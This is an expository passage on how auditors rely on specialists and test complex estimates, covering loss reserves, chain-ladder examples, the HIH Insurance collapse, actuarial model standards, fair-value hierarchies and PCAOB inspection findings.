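Others objected that auditors are not qualified to judge another profession's work. Under AU 336, auditors were not expected to have a specialist's expertise, and these commenters wanted to keep the lighter duties that went with that. Some members of the board's advisory group agreed that auditors may have no choice but to rely on certain specialists. One commenter wanted more weight given to professional requirements and certifications, which would have favored specialists from professions with strict standards, such as actuaries. Two feared that auditors would have to redo the specialist's work. Others pointed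 out that outside specialists may refuse to let auditors see their proprietary models.

The board kept the duty to evaluate but narrowed it. In the final rules, auditors "test" only the data the company produced. They do not have to redo the specialist's work or check that it meets every technical standard of the specialist's field. When they assess the specialist's ability, they consider the professional requirements the specialist must follow. Auditors do not need access to a proprietary model. Depending on the risk, they might read a description of it, test the company's own controls over the specialist's work, or compare the model's inputs with its output, running a different model alongside if necessary.

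This is a good answer for errors like the 90 percent, which an auditor can question without knowing geology. It is weaker for errors in the specialist's technical judgment. If the geologist has mistaken clay for limestone in the drill samples, the method will look sound and the assumptions normal, and an auditor would probably need another geologist to notice. The standards require auditors to decide whether they need a specialist of their own, but auditors have little reason to hire one when the report looks sound.

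Some commenters doubted that the rules were the problem. Inspectors had found auditors who failed to learn what methods a company's specialist used or to test the company's data, although AU 336 already required both. A stricter rule may not help when auditors ignore the existing one, and the Miller Energy case supports that view. The board replied that the old rule allowed too little work even when auditors followed it, though it did not expect the new rule to end the deficiencies. It had seen fewer problems with auditors' own specialists after some firms improved their procedures, but no similar improvement in how auditors handled the work of companies' specialists.

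### How auditors use specialists in practice

In *Evidence on the Initial Impact of New Requirements for Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2022), PCAOB staff looked for early effects of the new rules and of the rules on estimates that took effect at the same time. They surveyed 17 audit firms, interviewed 31 partners from those firms, and spoke to 21 audit committee chairs and company finance officers. They chose audits with complex estimates and heavy use of specialists, where the effects should have been largest.

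The rules had small effects. About a third of the firms reported that the rules had improved their audits, while the others generally said they already did most of what the rules required. Most partners put the extra time at less than 1 percent of the hours on an audit, and none had raised fees. Most of the effort went into preparation. The four largest firms spent an average of 48,700 hours each on training, though the average was 23,900 without the firm that spent the most.

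The staff also compared inspection data from before and after the change. Auditors became 4.8 percentage points more likely to use a specialist from their own firm and 10.5 points more likely to use the work of a company's specialist. Smaller firms accounted for most of both increases. Where auditors did use their own firm's specialists, the average hours those specialists spent on an audit did not change. The staff could not say whether the rules caused any of this, because other accounting and auditing rules changed in the same period and the pandemic disrupted both companies and audits. The board has not published a fuller review and says on its page *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements* that it is still evaluating the timeline.

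*Auditors, Specialists, and Professional Jurisdiction in Audits of Fair Values* (Griffith, 2019) drew on interviews with 28 auditors and 14 valuation specialists. The auditors only partly accepted the specialists' work and tended to make it conform to their own views. Griffith concluded that they used specialists "to create comfort, but not insight." An earlier paper, *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates* (Griffith, 2014), had already used interviews with 28 auditors, so the findings describe practice under the old rules.

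For *Auditors' and Specialists' Views About the Use of Specialists During an Audit* (2020), Boritz, Kochetova and colleagues interviewed 12 auditors and 22 specialists at six accounting firms. The specialists worked in tax, information technology, valuation and forensic accounting. Auditors felt pressure from regulators to use specialists but often tried to limit their involvement. They complained that overly meticulous specialists caused delays, overran budgets and harmed relations with clients. The specialists worried that these limits were hurting the quality of audits.

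Neither set of interviews can show how often an auditor's edits or limits led to a wrong number. *Auditors’ Use of In-House Specialists* (Barr-Pulliam, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2023) addresses that question more directly, using inspection data from 2006 to 2018. The share of audits with in-house specialists rose from 50 to 90 percent over the period, according to an earlier version of the study, *What Are the Determinants and Consequences of Auditor’s Use of In-House Specialists?*. Audits that used specialists more had more deficiencies in the audit work. Their clients were no more likely to have to correct their accounts later, but were more likely to write down goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that the buyer cannot assign to particular assets.

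The deficiencies do not show that specialists make audits worse, since auditors use specialists for large clients with difficult estimates, where there are more chances for error. The write-downs may mean that specialists help auditors challenge optimistic values, though this difference between clients could also explain the write-downs. Corrections are also an imperfect measure, because a company corrects only the errors that somebody finds. Together, the studies suggest that auditors can collect an expert explanation without making much use of it.

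### Why software is not a specialist

All these American rules define a specialist as a person or firm, so a program cannot be one. AU 336 excluded information technology (IT) experts because it treated their field as part of accounting and auditing, and the current rules do the same. An IT expert who takes part in an audit works under the ordinary supervision rules. ISA 620 also limits experts to individuals and organizations, but does not address whether IT lies outside auditing.

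During the 2017 consultation, some commenters asked the PCAOB to extend the rules to experts in technologies such as AI and blockchain. The board declined, reasoning in the SEC notice that auditors still need enough technical knowledge of their own to identify the risks in a company's information systems and design tests for them. It also considered the new rules flexible enough to accommodate advances in technology.

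AU 336 came close to letting an auditor accept a geologist's findings on the strength of the geologist's credentials, but no rule has ever allowed that for a program's output. A specialist can use a program, and the specialist's skill and reasons then support the result. The allowance for proprietary models seems to assume that there is such a specialist. A property valuer who keeps a spreadsheet secret can still tell the auditor why it gives one recent sale more weight than another. If the valuer's model is a neural network, the valuer can describe its data and test its outputs but may be unable to explain that weighting. The 2018 rules make no separate provision for this case.

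AU 336 required level 2 on the five-level scale for a specialist's work. The current rules require auditors to know the specialist's method, data and assumptions and also to judge them. Auditors who compare a closed model's inputs with its output reach part of level 3. The rules do not require level 4, even where the specialist could provide it. Instead, auditors rely on the specialist's credentials and independence from the company, their own tests of the company's data, and a licensed engineer's risk of losing the license over a careless report.

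## Actuarial estimates of insurance and pension liabilities

An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the policy will cost. If a driver injures a pedestrian in December, for example, lawyers may argue for two years before the insurer pays. So at the end of each year the insurer records a loss reserve, an estimate of what it still has to pay for accidents that have already happened, including those not yet reported. The reserve is usually the largest item on the balance sheet of a general insurer, which covers cars, houses and injuries at work. Actuaries, who specialize in the mathematics of insurance and pensions, usually make the estimate.

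### From past claims to a reserve

The chain-ladder method, a common technique, assumes that claims from recent years will grow the way claims from earlier years did. The table shows how much a small insurer has paid so far, in millions of dollars, for accidents in each of the past three years.

| Year of accident | Paid after 1 year | Paid after 2 years | Paid after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 165 |
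| 2 | 110 | 168 | |
| 3 | 120 | | |

For years 1 and 2 together, payments grew from 210 in the first column to 318 in the second, a development factor of 1.514 (318 / 210). Only year 1 has a figure in the third column, and its payments grew from 150 to 165, a factor of 1.10. The actuary applies these factors to the years that are still open.

| Year of accident | Paid so far | Projected final cost | Reserve |
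|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 | 0 |
| 2 | 168 | 168 × 1.10 = 184.8 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 × 318/210 × 1.10 = 199.9 | 79.9 |
| Total | 453 | 549.7 | 96.7 |

An auditor can repeat this arithmetic in a few minutes and trace the payments to claim files and bank records. The actuary must judge whether past development will repeat. The first factor rose from 1.50 for year 1 to 1.53 for year 2. If the actuary expects medical bills to keep rising and chooses 1.60, the reserve becomes $108.0 million. Raising this one factor by 6 percent adds 12 percent to the reserve.

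The example also assumes that payments stop after three years, and nothing in the table supports that. If every year's claims eventually cost another 5 percent, the reserve should be $124.2 million.

Changes inside the company can also distort the estimate. Suppose several claims handlers quit in year 3, and the resulting backlog reduces that year's payments from $120 million to $108 million. The insurer still owes the other $12 million, so the reserve for year 3 should rise to $91.9 million. But the chain ladder method projects from the lower payments and cuts the reserve to $71.9 million. Checking the calculation would not reveal the error, but asking the claims department how many files were waiting probably would.

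### How auditors test a reserve

The AICPA's *Auditing insurance entities' loss reserves* (1992), known as SOP 92-4, gave the auditors of property and liability insurers their own guidance. The draft that preceded it applied one common method to two types of data and discussed why the projections differed. Actuaries often compare a projection from payments alone with one from payments plus case estimates, the amounts that claims handlers expect to pay on each reported claim. Case estimates are available earlier than the factual record of payments, but handlers can misjudge them and managers can pressure handlers to change them. A large gap between the two projections gives the auditor a reason to investigate the cause.

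Under AU 336, the old standard on specialists, auditors could usually rely on a company's own employee, but not for loss reserves. A footnote in the PCAOB's text of the standard, citing SOP 92-4, called for a specialist who was not an employee or officer of the insurer. Auditors with enough knowledge and experience could fill that role themselves. Because the footnote excluded only employees and officers, a consulting actuary who earned most of their income from one insurer would have satisfied it, though the general rule on ties to the company still applied.

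The auditor's own actuary can also make an independent projection, usually with a range. In the example, an actuary might accept any first factor from 1.50 to 1.60 and allow up to 5 percent for payments after the third year. The reasonable range would then run from about $95 million to $136 million. If the insurer earns $20 million a year, that range spans about two years' profit, and the auditor would have little basis for objecting to a figure at either end. A range that wide is weak evidence, but the auditor can narrow it by asking for support for each assumption. The auditor can also track where the insurer's figure falls in the range each year, because an insurer that stays near the bottom may be biased even if every figure is within the range.

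Auditors learn little about this reserve by waiting for later payments, although that works well for a customer's overdue bill. If the insurer pays evenly through the next year, it will have paid only about $13 million of the $96.7 million by the end of February. Auditors therefore compare older reserves with what the insurer has paid since. Actuaries call this the run-off of the reserve.

Suppose another year has passed in the example. The chain ladder predicted that the insurer would pay $78.5 million that year for accidents in years 2 and 3. The insurer paid $98 million, which brought total payments to $190 million for year 2 and $196 million for year 3. It has already spent more than the reserve, and the year 3 claims are still open. Rerunning the chain ladder with the new figures puts the remaining cost at about $23 million, so the old reserve was about $24 million too low.

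One shortfall of this kind may be bad luck, but four in a row suggest that the method or the people applying it are biased. An auditor can see this without understanding the method. Investors can make a similar check. A 2015 American accounting update improved disclosures for short-duration insurance contracts, as Welch (2017) explains in *Loss Disclosures for Short-Duration Insurance Contracts (GAAP Filers)*. Insurers now publish tables showing how their estimates for each accident year changed over as many as ten years.

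### Models the actuary did not build

Actuaries face the same problem as auditors when they use another profession's model. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 convinced many actuaries that past losses were a very poor guide to the cost of rare disasters. They turned to catastrophe models, which simulate large numbers of storms or earthquakes and estimate the damage. Scientists, engineers and actuaries build these models together, and most actuaries are not experts in much of the science. In 2000, the Actuarial Standards Board first set rules for American actuaries in this position, in *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38*.

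The Actuarial Standards Board's current *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021), or ASOP 38, requires the actuary to have "a basic understanding" of the model. The actuary should know its main components and how they interrelate, which fields of expertise went into it, and how its developers or others tested it. The actuary should also evaluate whether the model suits the purpose and whether its output reasonably represents the risk. The effort should match how much the output matters to the result.

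Before relying on a model that experts developed, the actuary considers whether the developers are experts in the right field, how far other experts have reviewed the model and where they disagree, and whether anyone has certified it against an industry or regulatory standard. The actuary can rely on other experts to judge these points but should disclose the extent of that reliance.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses on the Florida coast, and a vendor's model puts the average hurricane loss at $12 million a year. The insurer's actuary cannot check the physics of the wind, but can move the houses 50 miles inland in the input data and see whether the loss falls. The actuary can also compare the model's output with a rival model's and with the insurer's losses in past storms. ASOP 38, which applies to both proprietary and open models, lists all these kinds of test.

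The Actuarial Standards Board's broader *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56) has covered models of every kind since October 2020. Under it, an actuary who has "a limited ability" to get information about someone else's model or "to understand the underlying workings" should disclose the extent of the reliance and make a reasonable attempt at a basic understanding of the model. That includes the developer's original purpose and the model's general operation, major sensitivities, and key strengths and limitations.

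ASOP 56 thus permits an actuary to use a partly opaque model, on condition of testing and disclosure. The "reasonable attempt" requirement is soft, since an actuary can make the attempt, fail, and still comply. Under a firmer paragraph, an actuary who communicates a model's results should understand its basic operations, important dependencies, major sensitivities and known weaknesses. The disclosure goes to the readers of the actuary's report, who may not include the company's investors.

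The board adopted ASOP 56 in December 2019, and consulting actuaries were still taking courses on it this October, such as the Conference of Consulting Actuaries' *Oasis of Clarity* (2026). The standard defines a model broadly enough to include a neural network, and some of its provisions suit one well. For predictive models, it suggests holding back some of the data from development to validate the model later. It also tells actuaries to consider overfitting, where a model matches its original data so closely that it predicts new data badly. An actuary could therefore use a neural network to project claims without being able to explain its internal mechanism, provided they could describe its general operation, identify its major sensitivities and test its output. However, the held-back data usually come from the same period as the rest, so the test would not show whether future claims will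 follow the same patterns.

### Pension obligations

A company that promises its workers a pension has to estimate how long they will stay, what they will earn and how long they will live. It then uses a discount rate to convert payments decades away into today's money. A payment of $1 million due in 20 years counts as $377,000 at a rate of 5 percent and $456,000 at 4 percent, so lowering the rate by one percentage point raises the obligation by 21 percent.

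Outsiders can check the discount rate. American and international accounting rules tie it to the yields on high-quality corporate bonds, which anyone can look up, and companies disclose the rates they use. An auditor who sees 5 percent at one company and 4 percent at others with similar workforces can ask why. Life expectancy is harder to check. Published tables give averages for large populations, but it takes decades to learn whether one company's retired miners will live as long as those averages.

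### HIH Insurance

In early 2000, HIH was the second-largest general insurer in Australia. It went into provisional liquidation on March 15, 2001, in what was then the country's largest corporate failure. The government appointed a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, under Justice Neville Owen. The *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (Australian Treasury, 2003) found that HIH collapsed mainly because it had not provided properly for future claims. The shortfall was between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion.

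Five months before HIH collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts showing assets of A$8.32 billion and liabilities of A$7.38 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2001). Underestimating the liabilities by 13 percent would have been enough to eliminate the A$940 million in net assets. About three quarters of those net assets were intangibles such as goodwill, according to the Institute of Actuaries of India's *Corporate Governance Risk Management* (2022). Excluding intangibles, an underestimate of roughly 3 percent would have eliminated the rest.

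The solvency rules gave insurers a reason to keep their claims provisions low. An insurer's assets had to exceed its liabilities by A$2 million, 20 percent of premium income or 15 percent of its claims provisions, whichever was greatest (Bailey 2003, *Report of the Royal Commission into HIH Insurance*, a note for members of Parliament). Lower provisions increased an insurer's reported surplus and could also reduce the surplus it had to hold.

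According to *HIH Case Study* (Song, 2024), which draws mainly on the Commission's report, HIH's managers deliberately underprovided and thought this was an efficient way to run an insurer. Actuaries in Australia often give a central estimate, which has no deliberate bias either way, and then recommend adding a margin. For example, ReturnToWorkSA's *Actuarial Review* (2025) recommends a provision for South Australia's workers' compensation scheme that has a 75 percent probability of being sufficient. HIH relied on reinsurance instead of a margin. Some of it was not really reinsurance, and one wrongly described arrangement inflated the profit in HIH's 1998–99 accounts by A$92.4 million.

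HIH's principal consulting actuary was David Slee. The board relied on the actuaries' reports and on Andersen's assessment of them. But Allan's *The HIH Collapse*, quoting the Commission, says that neither the board nor its audit committee ever received the reports or a summary of them, and that neither asked an actuary to come and answer questions.

Andersen, HIH's auditor, generally relied on extracts from the actuary David Slee's six-monthly reports, which "provided scant detail as to Slee's methodology and assumptions." It did not have its own actuary examine them. Owen was surprised to find that Andersen and Slee were not in direct contact. Andersen's internal system consistently rated HIH a maximum-risk client from 1998 to 2001, and its policies called for a rigorous review of the actuary's work.

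Work for HIH brought in 80 percent of Slee's revenue in 2000. Owen considered whether this had compromised Slee and declined to find that it had, partly because of the impression Slee made as a witness. The insurance regulator, APRA, later disqualified Slee from acting as an actuary for general insurers. It cited unrealistic assumptions and "uncritical acceptance" of management's data, and a tribunal upheld the decision, according to Insurance News' *APRA disqualification decision upheld*. An auditor who had judged Slee only on character and credentials might well have shared Owen's impression, so the assumptions needed to be examined separately.

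The data behind an estimate can also be manipulated. In 1999 HIH completed its takeover of a rival, FAI, without inspecting FAI's books. FAI's managers had manipulated claim estimates and concealed this from their own board, auditors, outside actuaries and regulator. A chain ladder magnifies such tampering. If the payments in the first table had included case estimates, every $1 million a manager cut from year 3 would have lowered the projected final cost by $1.67 million. By June 2000 HIH had recognized more than A$530 million of losses from FAI's low reserves.

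Owen also found little evidence that HIH's directors had compared earlier estimates with actual claims. That check required only HIH's own records, and it would probably have revealed the bias in the estimates for its older business. It would have been less useful for newer business, where there was little run-off to examine. Most of HIH's claims were recent because the company was growing so fast. Its premiums rose from A$1.1 billion in the year to June 1996 to almost A$3 billion in the year to June 2000, partly through FAI. In Britain it had moved into lines such as film finance, where its underwriters lacked experience.

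Before July 2002, Australian law gave actuaries only a small role in general insurance. Regulators could call for independent actuarial advice on an insurer's reserves but treated it as a last resort, as Finnis (2022) recalls. The rules that took effect that month required actuaries to disclose more about their methods. They also required insurers to add a margin to their reserves and hold capital in proportion to their risks, in case the estimates were wrong.

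### How long hindsight takes

How soon an insurer knows the cost of its claims depends on the business. It knows most of the cost of a hailstorm within a year. Insurance for workplace injuries, professional negligence and industrial disease is called long-tailed because claims can arrive and grow for decades. The Australian Treasury observed in its history of the HIH collapse that an insurer can often conceal past losses in such lines for long periods.

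Even the size of HIH's own deficit took time to emerge. In May 2001 the provisional liquidator estimated it at A$2.7 billion, or A$4 billion in the worst case, according to Insurance Journal's *HIH Liquidator Confirms Minimum $1.4 Billion Loss* (2001). Two years later the Commission put it between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion, although nobody at HIH any longer had a reason to understate it.

Asbestos claims take far longer. The building-products company James Hardie stopped making asbestos products in Australia in 1987, but the diseases they cause can appear 40 years after exposure. In May, KPMG (2026) published a new estimate of what the former James Hardie companies still owed at March 31, 2026. Each year its actuaries can compare the claims that arrived with those they projected, as KPMG (2020) did for the year to March 2020. The actuaries can correct bad assumptions in the next valuation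 as these comparisons gradually reveal them, but they cannot confirm the total until the last claim is paid.

An AI system that estimated reserves would face the same delay. It could build a record on car repairs within months, but that record would be weak evidence of how accurate its estimates were for injury claims that may still be open in 2046.

Auditors of loss reserves can normally reach level 4 on the five-level scale, because the actuary can give them the data, the factors and the spreadsheet. For a chain ladder, the same materials also get them to level 5. Even a complete explanation doesn't show whether past development will repeat. To judge that, auditors rely on independent projections, outside actuaries and the run-off of older reserves. Andersen did not reach level 2 at HIH, although it could have asked Slee for the full reports.

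## Fair values built on inputs no market shows

An actuary estimating a loss reserve can start from what the insurer has paid on earlier claims. Some assets have neither such a record nor a market price, but accounting rules often still require companies to state their fair value. KPM's *Modern Approaches To Fair Value Estimation* quotes the American definition of fair value, which is the price a company would receive for selling the asset in an orderly transaction between market participants on the date of the accounts. A company can look up that price for a share listed on an exchange, but for a private business or a contract that nobody trades, it has to estimate what a hypothetical buyer would pay.

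### Three Levels of input

In 2006 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued FAS 157, a fair value standard that sorts the inputs to a valuation by how observable they are in a market. This hierarchy is now in Topic 820 of the FASB's codified rules (ASC 820). The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) adopted it in 2011 in IFRS 13.

| Hierarchy | Inputs | Example |
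|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Prices quoted in an active market for the identical asset | A listed share |
| Level 2 | Other inputs that a market shows, directly or indirectly | A seldom-traded bond, valued from the yields on similar bonds |
| Level 3 | Inputs that no market shows | A private company, valued from its owner's forecasts |

An asset belongs in Level 3 if even one unobservable input is significant to its value. These Levels are grades of inputs and are unrelated to the five levels of explanation.

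Auditors often put more trust in fair values that come with less explanation. Nobody can say exactly why a listed share closed at $40 on December 31, because the price came from thousands of traders who did not record their reasons. Auditors accept that price with very little work, since the company could have sold at about that price. They trust a Level 3 value less, even though it usually comes with a much fuller explanation, including a spreadsheet and a memo defending each assumption.

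Companies must disclose more about Level 3 values. They must name the valuation technique, give figures for the significant unobservable inputs, and describe how the value would respond if those inputs changed. American rules allow that description to be in words alone. For financial instruments, IFRS 13 also requires numbers if reasonably possible changes in the inputs would alter the value significantly.

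Both boards considered requiring more in 2010. Under a proposal described in an IFRS Foundation staff paper, a company would have had to assess whether its unobservable inputs could reasonably have been different and disclose the resulting uncertainty. In most cases, the boards ended up requiring a written description instead of numbers. According to *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty* (Eilifsen, Hamilton and Messier, 2017), investors had supported disclosing the numbers, but the FASB noted a concern that readers might find the range of values "meaningless and possibly confusing."

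### One percentage point

Suppose an investment fund owns a private water company. The fund expects to receive $10 million from it next year and 2 percent more each year after that. The discount rate converts these payments into today's money, as it does for pensions, but here it also allows for the risk that they never arrive. At 10 percent, the first payment is worth $9.09 million today (10 / 1.10) and the second, of $10.2 million, is worth $8.43 million (10.2 / 1.10²). If the payments go on forever, the whole series adds up to a simple formula:

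value = next year's payment / (discount rate − growth rate) = 10 / (0.10 − 0.02) = $125 million

The table gives the value, in millions of dollars, for slightly different assumptions.

| Discount rate | 1% growth | 2% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 125.0 | 142.9 | 166.7 |
| 10% | 111.1 | 125.0 | 142.9 |
| 11% | 100.0 | 111.1 | 125.0 |

Suppose the fund's auditor has set materiality at $5 million. With growth held at 2 percent, a discount rate of 11 percent gives a value of $111.1 million and a rate of 9 percent gives $142.9 million, a difference of about $32 million, or more than six times materiality. Changing the rate by just a third of a percentage point moves the value by about $5 million, and no valuer can show that buyers of water companies require a return of 10 percent rather than 10.3 percent.

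This model has three inputs and one line of arithmetic, so the auditor understands it completely, which is level 5 on the explanation scale. That understanding does not narrow the spread. Waiting will not help much either, since 47 percent of the $125 million comes from payments more than ten years away.

### What the auditor has to test

Under the PCAOB's AS 2501, auditors who test a company's process should begin by identifying the significant assumptions. These ordinarily include any that could change the result substantially with a small adjustment, that management could easily bias, that rest on unobservable data, or that depend on what the company intends to do. The water company's discount rate meets at least the first three criteria.

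Auditors then judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, both individually and in combination. The table shows why the combination matters. An investor who expects more inflation might raise both the growth rate and the discount rate by a point, which leaves the value at $125 million. But if a fund took its 3 percent growth rate from a forecast of high inflation and its 9 percent discount rate from a forecast of low inflation, it would report $166.7 million, and an auditor who checked each rate separately might accept both.

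If the growth depends on laying pipes to a new town, the auditor also has to consider whether the company will lay them. Evidence includes the company's record of carrying out earlier plans, its budget, and whether it has the money and permits. Management's sensitivity analysis, which auditors must understand for critical estimates, can reveal bias as well as uncertainty. An auditor would have some reason to suspect bias if a fund tested only discount rates below 10 percent.

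For financial instruments, AS 2501 adds a test of unobservable inputs. Suppose the fund's holding consists of shares in the water company. To value them, the fund started with the 9 percent return that investors expect from listed water companies and added a point because private shares are hard to sell. The auditor has to understand how the fund arrived at that extra point. The auditor also has to consider whether other buyers would make the same adjustment and whether the fund considered the information available to it, such as last year's sale of a similar company.

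Auditors can also make their own estimate, often as a range. The range may include only reasonable outcomes supported by sufficient appropriate evidence, so an auditor cannot simply move the discount rate a percentage point in each direction. If the evidence supports discount rates from 9.5 to 10.5 percent, the range runs from $117.6 million to $133.3 million, and the fund's $125 million is acceptable. If the fund had recorded $140 million, the auditor would treat the $6.7 million above the range as a misstatement.

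The PCAOB set no special procedures for models. It told the SEC that evaluating a company's method already covers any model the method uses, and that a model the company built itself calls for more work than a commercial one. It also conceded that when a customized model produces the estimate, testing the company's process may be the auditor's only reasonable approach. The auditor then loses much of the protection that an independent figure gives.

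The international standard, ISA 540, is more specific. The IAASB revised it in October 2018 in response to more complex business conditions, according to the AUASB. Auditors assess how far uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity expose each estimate to error. If a company uses complex modeling, auditors must address whether it applied its judgments consistently and, where relevant, whether the model's design suits its purpose, whether changes since last year are appropriate, and whether any adjustments to the model's output are justified. They must also examine how management chose its figure from the possible ones and what it disclosed about the uncertainty. ISA 540 also forbids auditors from designing tests that favor confirming evidence over contradictory evidence.

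The older ISA 540 suggested that an auditor's range for an estimate was ordinarily adequate once narrowed to performance materiality, a working threshold set below materiality for the accounts as a whole. The revised version sets no maximum width, and under its guidance a reasonable range may be several times materiality, particularly in industries such as banking and insurance. The American standard sets no maximum either.

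### Accepting a number that may not be right

John Keyser, a director at the accounting firm McGladrey, told Compliance Week that "estimates are always wrong" and that auditors never get to the right answer. There may be no right answer on December 31, because nobody is buying the water company that day. Under the accounting rules, its value is what a typical buyer would pay, and well-informed buyers would disagree about that.

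Auditors therefore distinguish uncertainty from misstatement. If the fund records the company at $125 million and sells it a year later for $112 million, the recorded value was not necessarily a misstatement. It was one if the fund ignored evidence it had at the time, used a method the accounting rules don't allow, or chose a figure outside the range the evidence supports. Some commenters on AS 2501 argued that extra audit work could not improve numbers that are inherently uncertain. The PCAOB replied in the SEC notice that neither it nor auditors are responsible for limiting that uncertainty, which comes from the accounting rules, the economics of the asset and the need to predict the future.

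The reply is sound, because an auditor who insisted on a single correct value would have to reject honest estimates of the water company. But a wide range also gives management room to choose. Suppose a fund owns five such companies and records each $4 million above the middle of the auditor's range. Each value is acceptable by itself, but together they add $20 million to the fund's assets, four times materiality. For this reason, AS 2501 requires auditors to look for bias across all the estimates and in how they change from year to year, though such bias is harder to prove than a single value outside the range.

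Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) doubted that auditors can give ordinary assurance on the most uncertain estimates. They used published data from public companies to calculate how much small changes in the inputs would alter reported estimates. Hermanson, Kerler and Rojas (2017), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions Related to Fair Value Estimates*, quote their finding that changes within a reasonable range of uncertainty could have effects up to 50 times the materiality that large audit firms typically use. In some instances the change also affected net income. Christensen and colleagues thought that regulators and standard-setters might be asking for a level of assurance that nobody can supply, but they did not question the use of fair values or the competence of auditors.

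The figure of 50 is an extreme, and the effect of changing an input varies greatly between assets. Banks that own mortgage servicing assets earn fees for collecting payments on other lenders' mortgages. In sensitivity figures from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on the Effect of Capital Rules*, raising the discount rate by one point lowered the value of these assets by about 4 percent, compared with 11 percent for the water company. Raising the default rate by ten points lowered it by more than half.

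Bell and Griffin's *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) proposed that companies tell investors how uncertain their current estimates are and how accurate their past ones had been. Eilifsen and colleagues tested part of this idea in an experiment. Participants acting as investors saw a fair value with either a narrow range of possible outcomes or one about 15 times as wide. Some also saw the auditor's materiality threshold. Those who saw the threshold judged the more uncertain value less reliable, but those who saw only the range did not notice the difference. A control group that read only a general warning that the value was sensitive trusted it less than the participants who got numbers.

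Even participants who recognized the wide range as unreliable were no less willing to invest. That changed in a further experiment that let each person compare both companies. Investors seem to need a point of comparison to judge uncertainty, and published accounts rarely include one.

Disclosure may also weaken the audit. In *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions*, Griffin (2014) ran an experiment in which auditors evaluated fair values. They were most likely to demand an adjustment when the inputs were more subjective and the possible outcomes more spread out. They were less likely to demand one if the company added a note about the uncertainty, which would leave readers to deal with the doubtful number themselves.

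Investors treated Level 3 assets differently when the hierarchy was new. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) used American banks' quarterly reports for 2008 to estimate how much of each reported dollar at each Level was reflected in the banks' share prices. A dollar of Level 3 assets counted for less than a dollar of Level 1 or Level 2 assets. The gap was smaller at banks with stronger corporate governance, such as more independent boards, which suggests investors doubted the people making the estimates as well as the assets. However, all the data come from a financial crisis, when investors had unusual reasons for doubt.

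### Checking the company's model piece by piece

*Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous, 2015) reports how 24 very experienced auditors described their audits of fair values and similar estimates. Nearly all chose to test the details of management's estimate, although the standards also let them develop their own estimate or look at later events. They verified management's estimate element by element and seldom analyzed it as a whole. As a result, they missed inconsistencies with the company's other data or with outside conditions, and they left specialists to find and challenge the critical assumptions.

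For the water company, such an auditor would trace the $10 million to a budget, find the 3 percent in an industry forecast, match the 9 percent to a consultant's letter and recalculate the $166.7 million. Every item in the file would have support. Griffith and colleagues blamed habits carried over from simpler accounts, where checking each piece works well, and thought inspectors reinforced those habits. The interviews predate AS 2501, which puts more emphasis on bias and contradictory evidence. Because the interviews record what auditors said about their work, they cannot establish how many wrong values auditors accepted.

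It may be possible to change the habit. In an experiment in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates* (Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues, 2015), auditors whom the researchers put in a deliberative mindset became better at identifying unreasonable estimates. New rules may help less. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* predicted that the PCAOB's 2018 amendments would bring little improvement, because they do not require auditors to learn valuation and cannot reduce the uncertainty of fair values.

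For *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*, Cannon and Bedard (2017) collected data on individual audits, from the first risk assessment to the final adjustments. Auditors rated more uncertain values as riskier, and those ratings predicted where they would find problems. Specialists' procedures found the most problems, but companies seldom changed their accounts as a result. Only better supporting evidence and a wider range of problems explained the adjustments that lowered income.

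This points to a weakness in accepting any reasonable number. The more uncertain a value is, the harder it is for an auditor to prove that another value is better, so the company's figure tends to go unchanged where it most needs challenging. But a low rate of adjustments might also mean that most of the values were already acceptable, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations.

Glover, Taylor and Wu (2017) asked audit partners experienced in such work about current practice. As Eilifsen and colleagues note, the partners also reported estimates whose range of reasonable values exceeded materiality. In *The Gap between Auditing Experts’ Performance and Regulatory Expectations*, the same researchers traced disputes between audit firms and PCAOB inspectors partly to ambiguous standards. The partners' answers suggested that the inspection culture might have unintended effects on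 audit quality. Partners have an interest in saying so, but the 37 auditors surveyed by Hermanson and colleagues described a similar difficulty, saying that their greatest challenge with fair values was deciding whether they had done "enough."

### What inspectors find

Fair values accounted for 35.3 percent of the audit deficiencies in PCAOB reports on large firms in 2004 and 60.3 percent in 2009, according to a study that Hermanson and colleagues cite. More companies were using fair values by 2009, so the rise may not mean that auditors got worse at checking them.

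Deficiency rates have fallen sharply since 2023. The most serious deficiencies, listed in Part I.A of an inspection report, are those where the auditor lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the Big Four, the largest accounting networks. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the later ones from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

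| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The audit deficiency rate across all inspected firms fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2024. PCAOB staff reported in October that audit quality had kept improving in 2025 at a broad range of firms (Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

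These rates cover every part of an audit, so they don't show whether auditors have become better at testing estimates. Results for single areas give a partial view. At BDO, a large firm outside the Big Four, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits in 2025, down from 18 of 30 the year before. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that two audits had deficiencies in goodwill and intangible assets and two in long-lived assets, areas that often depend on forecasts.

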